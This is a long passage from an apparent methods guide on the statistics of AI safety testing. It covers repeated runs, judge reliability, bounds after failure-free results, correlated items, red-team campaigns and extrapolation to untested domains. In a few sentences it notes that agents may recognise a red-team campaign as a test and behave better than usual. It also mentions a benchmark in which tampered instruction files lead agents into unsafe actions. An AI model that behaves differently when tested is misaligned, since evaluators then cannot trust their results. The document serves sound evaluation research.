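Suppose the developer runs all 240 items five times and finds 12 unsafe replies among the 1,200 transcripts. The agent's replies are safe 99% of the time. If the 12 failures fall on 12 different items, the agent was safe on every try for 228 items, or 95%. If they fall on three items that it failed four times each, it was safe on every try for 237 items, or 98.75%. The agent is more dangerous in the first case with a user who keeps trying, because persistence will eventually work on more kinds of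 request. In the second case it has a narrower weakness, which the developer may be able to find and fix.

If an agent responds safely to an item with probability *p*, its chance of being safe on all of *k* independent tries is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. Using an observed pass rate for *p* overestimates this chance on average. Suppose an agent was safe on nine of ten runs and the developer wants to estimate its chance of being safe on all of five tries. The formula gives 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. A better estimate is the share of five-run subsets of the ten runs that contain no failure. Of the 252 subsets, 126 leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 50%. The developer would calculate this for each item and average over items.

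Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a capability test in which three models tried each problem five times. On the 76 problems that human experts could solve, the models tended to succeed either every time or never. On the harder problems, a far larger share of the correct answers came from problems that a model solved only once or twice in five attempts, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Releases BioMysteryBench To Evaluate AI Capabilities In Bioinformatics Research*.

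An agent that succeeds only some of the time is still worrying when the task is hazardous. If it solves a problem in 40% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. The user also has to recognise the correct answer, which may be difficult for a novice but easy for someone with a laboratory. Evaluators testing capability should therefore report how often the agent succeeds at least once in *k* tries, and count refusals separately because they can be mistaken for inability. For example, Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, counts BioMysteryBench tasks blocked by biology filters as failures.

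The error bars on Anthropic's accuracy figures come from resampling the attempts within each problem. They measure how much a score might change if the model tried the same problems again. They don't measure how much it might change with different problems, though a reader could easily think they do.

Each repeated run also has to produce a new judgment. When Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, sent the same replies to model judges several times, the service relaying the requests initially returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeats. Anyone who missed this would have concluded the judges were perfectly consistent.

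### Generalisability theory

Items, judges, runs and domains can all affect a score, and a developer with a limited budget needs to know which affects it most. Generalisability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source and uses those estimates to predict how reliable a different test design would be.

Suppose judge 1 gives agents A and B pass rates of 95% and 90%, and judge 2 gives them 92% and 87%. Judge 2 is harsher, which is a judge effect, but both judges put A five points ahead. If judge 2 had instead given them 88% and 93%, the judges would disagree about which agent is safer, and the scores would include an agent-by-judge interaction. Agents can interact with items and domains in the same way.

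To measure these effects, researchers give several agents the same items and have the same judges score all the replies. They then estimate a variance component for each source, which is the amount of variation that the source contributes. Hypothetical components for a pilot study, in squared percentage points, might be:

- 25 for real differences between agents
- 36 for agent-by-domain interaction
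- 9 for agent-by-judge interaction
- 900 for agent-by-item interaction within a domain, combined with variation between runs

The last number is large because a single item can only be passed or failed. Averaging shrinks each source of error in proportion to how many domains, judges or items the test includes. Leaving out smaller terms, the error variance when comparing agents is

error variance = 36 / domains + 9 / judges + 900 / items

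and reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences, 25 / (25 + error variance).

| Test design | Domain error | Judge error | Item error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 domains, 240 items, 1 judge | 6.0 | 9.0 | 3.75 | 0.57 |
| 6 domains, 480 items, 1 judge | 6.0 | 9.0 | 1.88 | 0.60 |
| 6 domains, 240 items, 3 judges | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.75 | 0.66 |
| 12 domains, 240 items, 1 judge | 3.0 | 9.0 | 3.75 | 0.61 |
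| 12 domains, 480 items, 3 judges | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.88 | 0.76 |

Doubling the number of items helps least, although most developers would probably try it first. Spreading the original 240 items over 12 domains helps slightly more and needs no extra transcripts. The calculation assumes that the tested domains are a random sample of the domains that matter, an assumption few benchmarks meet.

The method can only separate sources of variation that researchers have recorded, and some are easy to overlook. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. Information about a model's submitter accounted for about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture did. The paper also warns that many entries were modified copies of a few base models. A developer who estimates variance components from 20 versions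 of one agent has the same problem, because the versions amount to far fewer than 20 independent test-takers.

### The error that more items cannot reduce

In the table's first design, adding items would reduce the item error but not the other two terms. Even with unlimited items, reliability could not exceed 25 / (25 + 6 + 9), or 0.63, which is less than three judges achieve with the original 240 items.

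Anand studied this limit using 350,000 judgments, in which model judges scored replies from 0 to 5. The items came from three general benchmarks for chatbots and a fourth set that Anand built. For a test with one judge and no separate domains, the highest possible reliability is

(variance between systems) / (variance between systems + system-by-judge variance)

This formula does not include the number of items. If a judge consistently prefers one system's style, having it score another thousand replies will only measure that preference more precisely.

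The limit depends on which judges count as acceptable. On MT-Bench, one of the chatbot benchmarks, it was 0.60 for a pool of nine judges that included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, and 0.798 for the six current models in that pool. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items would take 25 judges like those in the full pool, or five like the current models. With the six current models, the other three sets of items all had limits above 0.8, so the problem is not always serious.

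Changing the judge's instructions can reduce the number of judges needed. Anand replaced a general scoring guide with MT-Bench's own, which has a 1–10 scale and supplies reference answers for some questions. With the same systems, items and judges, the limit rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 items fell from 18 to three. This is consistent with SciHazard, in which a checklist made a model judge agree much better with experts.

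Asking judges which of two replies was better raised the limit to 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, so evaluators need to run each comparison in both orders. Comparisons are also less useful for certification, because a judge can prefer the developer's agent to another agent even when both have revealed a protocol they should have withheld.

These results come from judging the general quality of chatbot replies. Judges may disagree less about whether a reply contains a workable poison recipe, but the formula still applies. The developer should measure the system-by-judge variance instead of assuming it is small.

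A panel also needs judges from different model families. Among open-weight judges, those from different families disagreed about twice as much as those from the same family, so three judges from one company may agree because they share a blind spot.

High reliability doesn't show that the judges are right. On a set of news summaries, moving from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with human experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

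### What a reliability of 0.251 means

Gringras applied generalisability theory to safety benchmarks. The main study has 60,112 scored evaluations of six models on four benchmarks, which test social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three harnesses, and the harnesses' effects varied greatly between models.

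A separate experiment with 4,400 evaluations compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items. The format changed most pass rates by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Pass rates on the open-ended versions were 4.8 points higher for social bias, 5.7 higher for truthfulness and 19.6 higher for sycophancy, but 9.2 lower for general knowledge. The least sycophantic of five models was GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice items (57.1%, against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6) but Opus on open-ended ones (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

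A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones, so the score gaps between the two formats combine the effects of format and scoring. They aren't evidence that either format made the models behave more safely. A developer that switches formats between two versions of its agent could mistake such a gap for progress.

Gringras then asked how reliably an average over all four benchmarks would rank the models if someone repeated the study with other benchmarks and harnesses of the same kind. The estimated reliability was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

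The interval is so wide because the calculation estimates how much models differ using only five models. (The sixth had no valid results on sycophancy.) To get the interval, Gringras repeatedly drew five models at random from those five, allowing repeats, and recalculated the reliability each time. Another 60,000 evaluations of the same models would do little to narrow the interval.

The data are therefore compatible with both an average that is useless for ranking models and one that ranks them very well, so they don't show that the true reliability is close to 0.251. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, and including the sixth model by a different method gave 0.37. Gringras predicts a reliability of 0.51 for a study with 12 benchmarks and eight harnesses, but that prediction depends on the same five models.

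The interval is also a poor guide to the individual results. The bias benchmark has 800 items, which is enough to estimate a model's pass rate on that kind of item fairly precisely. The difficulty comes from combining benchmarks on which the models rank differently. Interaction between models and benchmarks made up about 59% of the variance in the analysis, so reporting each benchmark separately seems more sensible than searching for a better average.

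Gringras concludes that a single combined score should not determine whether a model is released. This is good advice, but the reliability coefficient is not the best argument for it. The coefficient measures how well a test ranks models, but a release decision requires comparing one model with a fixed standard.

### Ranking agents and passing one

Anand distinguishes relative error, which matters when comparing systems, from absolute error, which matters when comparing a score with a fixed standard. If a harsh judge marks two borderline transcripts as unsafe for every agent, the ranking stays the same, but the developer's agent drops from 240 passes to 238 and misses its pass mark of 239. Absolute error therefore includes the harshness of the judges and the difficulty of the items and domains, which cancel out in a ranking.

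This makes absolute error larger, but a pass decision can tolerate a lot of error if the agents are far from the mark. Robert Brennan and Michael Kane proposed an index in 1977 that takes the distance into account:

(*V* + *d*²) / (*V* + *d*² + absolute error variance)

*V* is the variance between agents, and *d* is the distance between their average score and the pass mark. In the table's first design, *V* is 25 and the relative error variance is 18.75. If harshness and difficulty raise the error variance to 40, the index is 0.38 when the pass mark equals the average score. Moving the pass mark 20 points away from the average raises the index to 0.91, even though the test and the agents are the same.

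The developer's own test shows the same thing for individual agents. It has 240 items and allows one failure. Assuming that the items are independent and the judge makes no mistakes, the results for four agents would be:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing | Chance that two such tests give the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| 0.1% | 97.5% | 95.2% |
| 0.7% | 50% | 50% |
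| 5% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |

The first agent fails half as often as the second, but the test is very bad at telling them apart. They tie 72% of the time, the safer agent scores better 19% of the time, and the more dangerous one scores better 9% of the time. Both agents pass in about 97% of cases. If every submitted agent were this safe, the test's reliability for ranking them would be close to zero, but its pass decisions would still be highly consistent.

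The third agent is well within the developer's limit of 1 in 50, but it has only about an even chance of passing. Acceptable agents often fail when the pass mark is strict.

The developer cannot look up its own agent in this table because it doesn't know the agent's true failure rate. The agent with a 0.7% failure rate would also get a perfect score about one time in five.

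## How many items a claim about tested domains needs

Passing all 240 items makes a high failure rate implausible, at least for requests like those in the six tested domains, but it doesn't show that an agent never fails.

### The upper bound after a clean result

If an agent fails each request independently with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* items in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

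(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 240 items the bound is 1.2%, or about 1 in 81. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score.

The bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients and had not yet seen a particular complication. With ten items, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

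The same formula gives the number of clean items a claim needs. A bound of 5%, the 1-in-20 limit that xAI once used, requires 59 items. The developer's limit of 1 in 50 requires 149, a bound of 1% requires 299, and a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995. If the possibility of a rare disaster lowered the tolerable rate to 1 in 5,000, the developer would need nearly 15,000.

These bounds apply to the average failure rate across the tested domains, weighted by each domain's share of the test items. The developer has only 40 items in virology, so its bound for virology alone is 7.2%. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 50 in each of the six domains, it would need to test 149 items per domain without a failure, or 894 in total.

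### One or two failures

When an agent fails some items, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate at which it would fail that many or fewer 5% of the time.

| Items | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% | 10.3% |
| 240 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

With one failure in 240 items, the bound is 1.96%, just under the developer's limit, so the pass mark is 239. A test that allowed two failures would need at least 313 items to support the same claim.

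The developer has to set the number of items and the number of permitted failures before the test. If it ran 149 items, saw a failure, extended the test to 236, saw a second failure and extended it to 313, a bad agent would have three chances to pass, and the overall risk of approving it would be more than 5%.

### What a 1% failure rate means in use

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a failure rate by the number of requests to get an expected number of incidents. At a rate of 1%, a million hazardous requests would lead to about 10,000 unsafe replies. If the million includes all uses of the agent and only one in a thousand is hazardous, the expected number is ten. The forecast also depends on what counts as a failure, so the paper repeats the calculation under three definitions, the narrowest counting only harmful replies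 and the broadest including gibberish.

The upper bound is a poor forecast of an agent's failure rate. Suppose a laboratory has an old agent that is known to fail 3% of the time and a new one that has passed 59 items out of 59. If the laboratory compared the new agent's upper bound of 5% with the old agent's 3%, it would keep the old agent, although the new one is probably safer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can lead to bad later decisions in this way.

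The paper recommends starting from a prior that reflects what the assessor knows, partly because priors meant to express ignorance can give different estimates. For the developer's 240 clean items, a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely gives an expected rate of 0.41%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.21%.

### Related items count for less

All these figures assume that the items are independent. If the developer had written 60 requests and made four versions of each, the 240 passes would be weaker evidence than 240 passes on unrelated requests.

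Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of items in each group and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike results are within a group. It is 0 when results in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 when each group passes or fails as a whole. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would be about as informative.

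With four versions of each request and a *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the 240 items provide as much information as 96 unrelated ones. This raises the bound from 1.2% to 3.1%, which means that even a perfect score would not support the developer's limit of 1 in 50. A perfect score on 149 unrelated requests would support that limit.

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether tampered instruction files and other local materials can lead an agent into unsafe actions when the user's request is harmless. It has 155 cases based on 47 ordinary tasks, or about 3.3 per task. If *ρ* were 0.5, an assumed value, the design effect would be 2.15 and the 155 cases would be equivalent to about 72 independent ones. For an agent that passed them all, the bound would rise from 1.9% to 4.1%.

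Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that putting an effective sample size into the exact formula is only approximate, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from group to group. With the same *ρ*, that model gives a bound of about 3.3% for the 155 cases and 2.4% for the developer's 60 groups of four, which is still over the limit.

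### How large the correlation can be

The developer cannot estimate *ρ* from its own perfect score, because the results don't vary. It would have to run the items on agents that sometimes fail, and *ρ* could turn out to be much higher than 0.5. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance decisions, generates about 45 questions per rule on average. Across 30 models, *ρ* averaged 0.896, so each group of 45 was worth little more than one independent question. Accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error for a model that scores 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

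Writing more versions of the same request soon stops helping, because a group of versions can never count as more than 1/*ρ* independent items. With a *ρ* of 0.5, that limit is two items, however many versions there are. The same limit applies to repeated runs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same answers ten times and found that, on one benchmark, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

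Small correlations also matter when groups are large. Kaur calculates that with 25 items per group, a *ρ* of only 0.1 reduces the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal size. Salako warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) that in the worst case even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to "seriously misplaced confidence".

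Some benchmarks don't record which items belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) infers the groups from the similarity of the prompts and reports that widely used benchmarks contain fewer independent prompts than their item counts suggest.

### Grouped intervals in BioDisclose

*BioDisclose* is a good example of how to report results on related items. Its 480 prompts come from 24 scenarios, each written in 20 ways. It calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing 24 scenarios at random, allowing repeats, and keeping all 20 prompts from each scenario together. Claude Sonnet 5 gave away technical detail on 9.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval of 3.1% to 16.7%. Treating the 480 prompts as independent would have given an interval of roughly 7% to 12%.

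The width of the grouped interval implies a *ρ* of about 0.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. The same calculation gives about 0.36 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 0.03 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose failures were spread much more evenly across the scenarios. The correlation therefore depends on the agent as well as the benchmark, and a developer that uses a value from another agent should choose a high one.

This resampling method can't measure uncertainty when there are no failures. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed no technical detail on any of the 80 pathogen biology prompts, so every resample would also contain no failures, and the interval would run from 0% to 0%. The 80 prompts come from four scenarios. If the prompts were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3.7%. If each scenario passed or failed as a whole, it would be 53%. With a *ρ* of 0.3, the rough method gives about 22%.

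Four groups are also too few to measure the correlation. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that grouped standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups, and cites simulations from clinical research showing that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate *ρ* precisely. A better plan is to write more scenarios and fewer versions of each.

### Counting attempts as items

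Repeated attempts can inflate an item count in the same way. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, and one Anthropic result counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither count can be used in the formula as the number of independent trials without adjustment. A reported "0%" with no denominator is even less useful, since it may be a small nonzero rate rounded down.

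Kaur found a similar difficulty in the model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

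An upper bound says which failure rates are hard to reconcile with a clean result. Kaur asks a different question, which is how much the result should change an assessor's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the agent has some worrying failure rate *p*, or that its rate is half as high. After *n* clean items, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]<sup>*n*</sup>

An assessor multiplies the odds of the worrying hypothesis by this ratio, which is 0.087 for the developer's 240 items and a *p* of 2%. An assessor who began with even odds between 2% and 1% would then give the 2% hypothesis a probability of about 8%.

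Kaur expresses the strength of the evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds in favour of the safer hypothesis, two bits quadruple them, and so on. For a test of 520 items, the size of AdvBench, the evidence almost disappears as the worrying rate falls:

| Worrying failure rate | Evidence from 520 clean items | Odds of the safer hypothesis multiplied by | Clean items needed to double the odds |
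|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.779 bits | 13.7 | 138 |
| 0.1% | 0.375 bits | 1.30 | 1,386 |
| 0.01% | 0.038 bits | 1.03 | 13,862 |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits | 1.003 | 138,629 |

Passing every item is strong evidence that an agent does not fail often, because an agent that did would probably have failed at least once. An agent with a 1% failure rate should fail about five of the 520 items, so even a result with one failure would favour the hypothesis that the agent is safer than that. An agent with a 0.001% failure rate and a safer one would both almost certainly pass every item.

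Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 trials, and that a result is informative only if it at least doubles the odds. Under those assumptions, no clean benchmark result is informative about failure rates below about 1.4 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, or 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular chemical or biological risk falls below this rate, because nobody has measured the rates well enough.

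The line depends on the number of trials and the standard of evidence. A developer that could run ten million trials instead of 100,000 would lower it a hundredfold. But doubling the odds is a weak standard for a serious danger. If a wrong approval is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, an assessor who starts with even odds needs evidence that shifts them a hundredfold, and the line for 100,000 trials rises to about 1 in 11,000.

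The calculation also assumes that the trials are roughly independent, that the scoring rule stays fixed, and that the test requests resemble those in use. Kaur shows why the last assumption matters. If nearly all the failures occur on a kind of request that the test almost never includes, a test with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in use. AdvBench would support a weaker claim than the table suggests, because so many of its 520 items are near-copies of each other.

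### Tests that separate safe from unsafe agents sharply

Ordinary benchmark items are weak evidence about rare failures because safe and unsafe agents both pass nearly all of them. A test on which they behave very differently needs far fewer trials. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the agent is safe rise ninefold (3.17 bits of evidence). A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 items without a failure to provide that much evidence about a failure rate of 0.1%. Three independent campaigns that all failed would multiply the odds by 729.

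To interpret a failed campaign, we need its success rate against safe agents as well as unsafe ones. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe agents, its failure would raise the odds that an agent is safe by only half. Red teams tend to report how often their attacks work, but an attack that works on every agent is no help in distinguishing safe agents from unsafe ones.

These percentages are illustrative, and the real ones are hard to get. To find the first percentage, the developer has to run the campaign on agents it knows to be unsafe, perhaps versions of its own agent without the safety training. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. That first percentage will be too high if the agent being certified recognises the campaign as a test and behaves better than usual.

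A red-team campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes hundreds of prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones. A second trial means starting again with different people or a new random seed. A campaign that fails to break the agent makes it less likely that a determined attacker could, but it does not establish the developer's claim that the agent fails on fewer than 1 in 50 of the hazardous requests that laboratory staff make.

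### The same limit in software engineering

Engineers reached similar conclusions about aircraft software more than 30 years ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be no more than one in a billion. A system that only just met it would run for about ten billion hours before failing. Observing one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

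Fixing bugs as they appear does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data on six programs whose developers had done this, and extrapolated the trend to the point where the programs would meet the requirement. Finding the last bug that needed fixing would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, because the bugs that survive longest are those that rarely cause failures.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Similarly, an assessor who initially treated every failure rate as equally likely would give the developer's agent about an even chance of handling the next 240 similar requests without a failure.

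Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Some later writers had quoted fixed limits, such as 1 in 10,000, but Littlewood and Strigini said they had never proposed one. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and in such tests, they wrote, doubts about the test equipment and about the program that decides whether each output is correct matter more than the number of trials. A developer could now run a million automated items, but if the judging program cannot recognise one kind of dangerous protocol, the test will report no failures of that kind, whatever the agent does.

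### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how it was built and how its predecessors behaved. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but it normally needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which doesn't require assessors to specify a complete prior. They state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion.

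Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before testing, that an agent fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 requests, and wants to be 95% sure that it fails on no more than 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where an agent that exceeds the limit is most likely to pass the test. The assessor then needs 830 items without a failure, compared with 2,995 for a 95% bound from testing alone. If the agent passed all of the developer's 240 items and no others were tested, the assessor's confidence would rise from 90% to about 92%.

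The saving is real, but most of the final confidence comes from the prior, so the assessor has to justify the prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for someone with no other knowledge, the expected chance of success on the next attempt after *n* successes in *n* attempts is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach a 90% chance that a new agent meets the 1-in-10,000 standard, the developer would need eight earlier agents that had all met it, and confirming that for each one by testing alone would have taken about 30,000 clean items. The new agent would also have to be similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Similarity is unlikely to be easier to measure for language models, which can change a good deal from one version to the next.

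Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied tests that may be related to one another. They found that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, failure-free testing can eventually make them less confident, because a long run without failures may also suggest that the tests are all repeating the same result. They also found that each additional failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed.

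Evidence can also accumulate during use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged deployment, in which a developer limits use at first to contain the risk, then expands it as the system continues to operate safely. The developer of a research agent could start with a few laboratories and have a person check every experiment, as long as a single failure at that stage would not be a catastrophe.

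Another option is to require less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than 1 in 10,000 times, so plants needed separate protection as well. For a research agent, that could be a human reviewer or a restricted list of reagents. If the agent fails on 1 in 100 hazardous requests and a reviewer misses 1 in 100 of the bad plans, the combined failure rate will usually be higher than 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is true even when two safeguards are built separately, because some inputs are hard for both. For example, a request disguised well enough to fool the agent may well fool the reviewer too.

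## How many domains must be tested before a claim covers an untested one

The 1.2% bound on the developer's agent applies to requests like the 240 in its test, none of which came from toxicology. To sell the agent to toxicology laboratories, the developer has to argue that clean results in all six tested domains make a clean result in a seventh likely. The strength of that argument depends on how much an agent's behaviour varies between domains and how the developer chose the six.

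### The average domain and the next domain

A claim that an agent rarely fails in new domains could mean that its average failure rate across them is low, or that its failure rate will be low in whichever domain comes next. A regulator estimating the total harm across all of an agent's users needs the average, but a toxicology laboratory needs the failure rate in toxicology, which could be high even when the average is low.

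The average is easier to bound, but the bound has to account for correlation between items in the same domain. If the intraclass correlation is 0.1, the design effect for 40 items per domain is 4.9, so the 240 items give about as much information as 49 independent ones. The upper bound on the average then rises from 1.2% to 5.9%. The beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends gives an upper bound of 3.2%. Both adjusted bounds are above the developer's limit of 1 in 50 (2%).

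Writing more items for the same six domains would hardly help, because at this correlation a domain can never count for more than ten independent items. Spreading the same 240 items over more domains helps a lot:

| Domains | Items in each | Equivalent independent items | Upper bound on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 49 | 5.9% |
| 12 | 20 | 83 | 3.6% |
| 24 | 10 | 126 | 2.3% |
| 40 | 6 | 160 | 1.9% |

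For the next domain, the relevant quantity is the share of domains in which the agent is unsafe, meaning that it fails on more than 1 in 50 hazardous requests. Each domain now counts as a single trial. If the six domains were a random sample, an agent that is unsafe in 39% of all domains would still have a 5% chance of drawing six safe ones. Passing all six therefore leaves open the possibility that nearly two domains in five are unsafe. The same formula gives the number of clean domains needed for a stronger claim, and the last column multiplies that number by the 149 clean items that each domain needs:

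| Share of unsafe domains to rule out | Clean domains needed | Items at 149 per domain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 2,086 |
| 10% | 29 | 4,321 |
| 5% | 59 | 8,791 |
| 1% | 299 | 44,551 |

An agent that fails on 1 in 50 requests in a domain has a 45% chance of passing all 40 test items there. Six clean results are therefore compatible with up to 71% of domains being at or over the limit, rather than 39%.

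Fewer items per domain are enough if the agent fails often in bad domains. The earlier calculation assumed that the agent was either almost perfect in toxicology or failed on 40% of hazardous requests, and it justified approval only if the probability of the bad case was below 5%. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every share of bad domains as equally likely, and the agent then passes in *n* randomly chosen domains. The chance that the next domain is bad is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 12.5% after six domains and falls below 5% only after 19. An agent that fails 40% of the time has a 0.2% chance of passing all 12 items in a domain, so the developer could have met this standard with its original 240 items by testing 12 in each of 20 random domains.

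### A domain that goes worse than the rest

The correlation of 0.1 was an assumption, and it cannot be estimated from the developer's perfect score. Estimating it requires results from other agents, or from items hard enough that this agent fails some of them.

Suppose a second agent takes the same test and fails 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 6 of the 40 items in the six domains. Its average failure rate is 5%, and the standard deviation *s* of the six rates is 5.2 percentage points. A rough 95% prediction interval for the rate in a new domain is

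mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

Here *k* is the number of domains, and *t* is a multiplier that increases as *k* decreases (2.57 for six domains). The result is 5% ± 14.6 points, so the failure rate in the next domain could be about 20%.

Testing more domains would not narrow this interval much, because it makes the average more certain without reducing the differences between domains. If the agent had the same average and spread over 60 domains, the developer could place the average between about 3.6% and 6.4%, but the prediction interval for a new domain would still reach 16%.

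The normal approximation is crude here, since its interval starts at an impossible −10%. Failure rates tend to bunch near zero with an occasional high value, which a symmetrical curve cannot represent. The formula also mixes real differences between domains with random variation from testing only 40 items in each. Even if the agent's true failure rate were 5% in every domain, chance alone would give the six results a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points.

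The beta-binomial model handles both problems because it draws each domain's true rate from a skewed distribution between 0% and 100% and accounts separately for chance variation in the items sampled. Fitted to these six results, it gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.03 and a range of roughly 0.4% to 15% for the next domain's rate, with about a 75% chance that the rate exceeds 2%. This range is still too narrow because it treats the fitted distribution as exact, even though it is based on only six domains. A Bayesian version that allowed for that uncertainty would give a wider range.

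### Differences between domains in published results

SOSBench has 500 hazardous requests in each of six domains, enough to estimate the intraclass correlation from real data. In Jiang and colleagues' published results, GPT-5's rate of policy violations has a standard deviation of 13.6 points across domains, and chance in the selection of items accounts for only about 1.7 points. The intraclass correlation is 0.11, close to the value assumed for the developer's agent. It varies between models, from 0.14 for GPT-4.1 to 0.03 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.01 for Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning on.

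A direct way to test extrapolation is to hide one domain and predict it from the other five:

| GPT-5's hidden domain | Actual rate | Average of the other five | Top of the 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 10.8% | 22.4% | 66% |
| Chemistry | 12.2% | 22.1% | 66% |
| Medicine | 33.2% | 17.9% | 59% |
| Pharmacology | 41.8% | 16.2% | 45% |
| Physics | 10.4% | 22.4% | 65% |
| Psychology | 14.2% | 21.7% | 67% |

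The predictions are wrong by 14 percentage points on average. All six actual rates fall inside their predicted intervals, but intervals such as zero to 66% are too wide to be useful to a laboratory.

Results from other models can improve the prediction. Models that do well in one domain tend to do well in others, as we would expect if each model had a single disposition to decline hazardous work. Across the 26 models that Jiang and colleagues tested, violation rates in biology and pharmacology have a correlation of 0.90. For GPT-5, a straight line fitted to the other 25 models predicts a pharmacology rate of 39% from its biology rate, close to the actual 41.8%. For Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning on, the same method predicts 38%, but the actual rate was 11.2%.

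Much of the correlation reflects the large gap between the safest and least safe models. Among the seven models with overall rates below 25%, the correlation falls to 0.62. Those seven are the better comparison for a candidate for certification, although they are too few to give a precise figure and all date from 2025. Predicting an agent's toxicology results this way also requires toxicology results from other agents, and anyone who has those also has toxicology items to run on the developer's agent.

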